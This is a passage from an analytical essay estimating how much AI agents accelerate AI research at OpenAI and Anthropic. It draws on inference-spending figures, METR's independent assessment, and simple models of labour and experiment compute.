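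A laboratory that keeps its old chips gains nothing from this. A laboratory whose chips improved in line with the world's stock would have gained 4.6 times the AI labour and 2.6 times the arithmetic for its experiments. If AI did all the research, the equal-weights formula from the previous section implies that the laboratory's research effort would rise by a factor of √(4.6 × 2.6), or about 3.5, without any improvement in its models. Reinforcement learning experiments would gain more than the formula implies, because they generate a lot of text.

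### What researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on internal use. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. METR assumes that a human researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as the researcher, and the 90th percentile's nearly six times as much. Serving these tokens costs OpenAI less than the list price, but if customers would have bought the same capacity, the list price is closer to the revenue the company gives up.

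Total agent running time passed total human working time in June and had reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August. Agents still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

Willison estimated from OpenAI's chart that median spending was about $50 a day in April, $150 to $165 from June into July, and $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, Astra's higher price explains part of the jump. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so moving the same work to it could raise daily spending from $165 to about $410.

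OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on inference about every month, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research organisation, but as a hypothetical example, 2,000 people using an average of $2,000 of inference a day each would use $1 billion in a working year. That would be 4% of R&D compute if half of the $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D, and monthly doubling would bring it to 100% in under five months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about automated AI research, projected that a leading company would eventually use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

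Some of this spending is easy to cut. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger's 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each in a month, and that an optimised setup would have cost about $3,000 each.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it limits its researchers' tokens, though it calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It does describe restricting access to one model, Astra. On August 7, it confined work on Astra to more secure systems because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in this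 comparison and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so using chips to run agents leaves fewer for experiments.

### Two estimates of acceleration at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous to work by similar models. Averaging many ratings would not remove a consistent bias. A moderate bias probably couldn't explain the whole rise, but the 26% figure is much less certain than the rise itself.

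The share of work that AI does also differs from the speed-up it produces. If AI removed 26% of the human work and left the rest unchanged, the same staff could complete about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). The actual gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people spend time supervising it.

Code output is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's effective output more than doubled under all the standard economic models he tried. For example, if output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only code increases eightfold, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

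METR looked at the results instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from eleven weeks of work with access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

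| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because developers differ in how closely they tune their models to benchmarks. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who left out unreleased models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

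METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and a smaller part of the acceleration in late 2025. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions make the 80% figure much weaker public evidence than the 1.9.

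Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. Its public August report said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by July. In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

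### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger gain in labour. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year and compute stays on its old trend, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. If labour and experiments have equal weight in algorithmic progress, tripling its pace without extra experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at this step, then raises the figure to around 10 because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain, but self-reports are weak support for so large a figure.

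The calculation assumes that compute for experiments also stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, since a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. When Tadepalli adds enough growth in R&D compute to match the gain in labour, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Public figures don't show whether Anthropic's R&D compute grew that much.

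A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger started in 2024, suggests a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so it could be getting the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Another acceleration in 2027 without a new training method would weaken this explanation.

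### The missing test on a fixed budget

In Greenblatt's proposed model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. The table shows combinations of labour and experiment compute that would each make software progress twice as fast under this model. The first two columns are relative to the old trend.

| Experiment compute | Labour | Pace from the labour gain alone |
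|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| 4.7 | 1 | no change |

Without a figure for experiment compute, automation could account for all of the doubling or none of it. Even the figures in the last column are too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because they leave out the compute needed to run the agents. By the same formula, progress would be 5% slower if the agents took 10% of the chips used for experiments, and 27% slower if they took half.

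Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic held its compute constant while its researchers adopted agents. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but also that its available compute had grown a lot since 2025. METR's speedrun had a fixed budget, but its model was thousands of times smaller than those the laboratories train.
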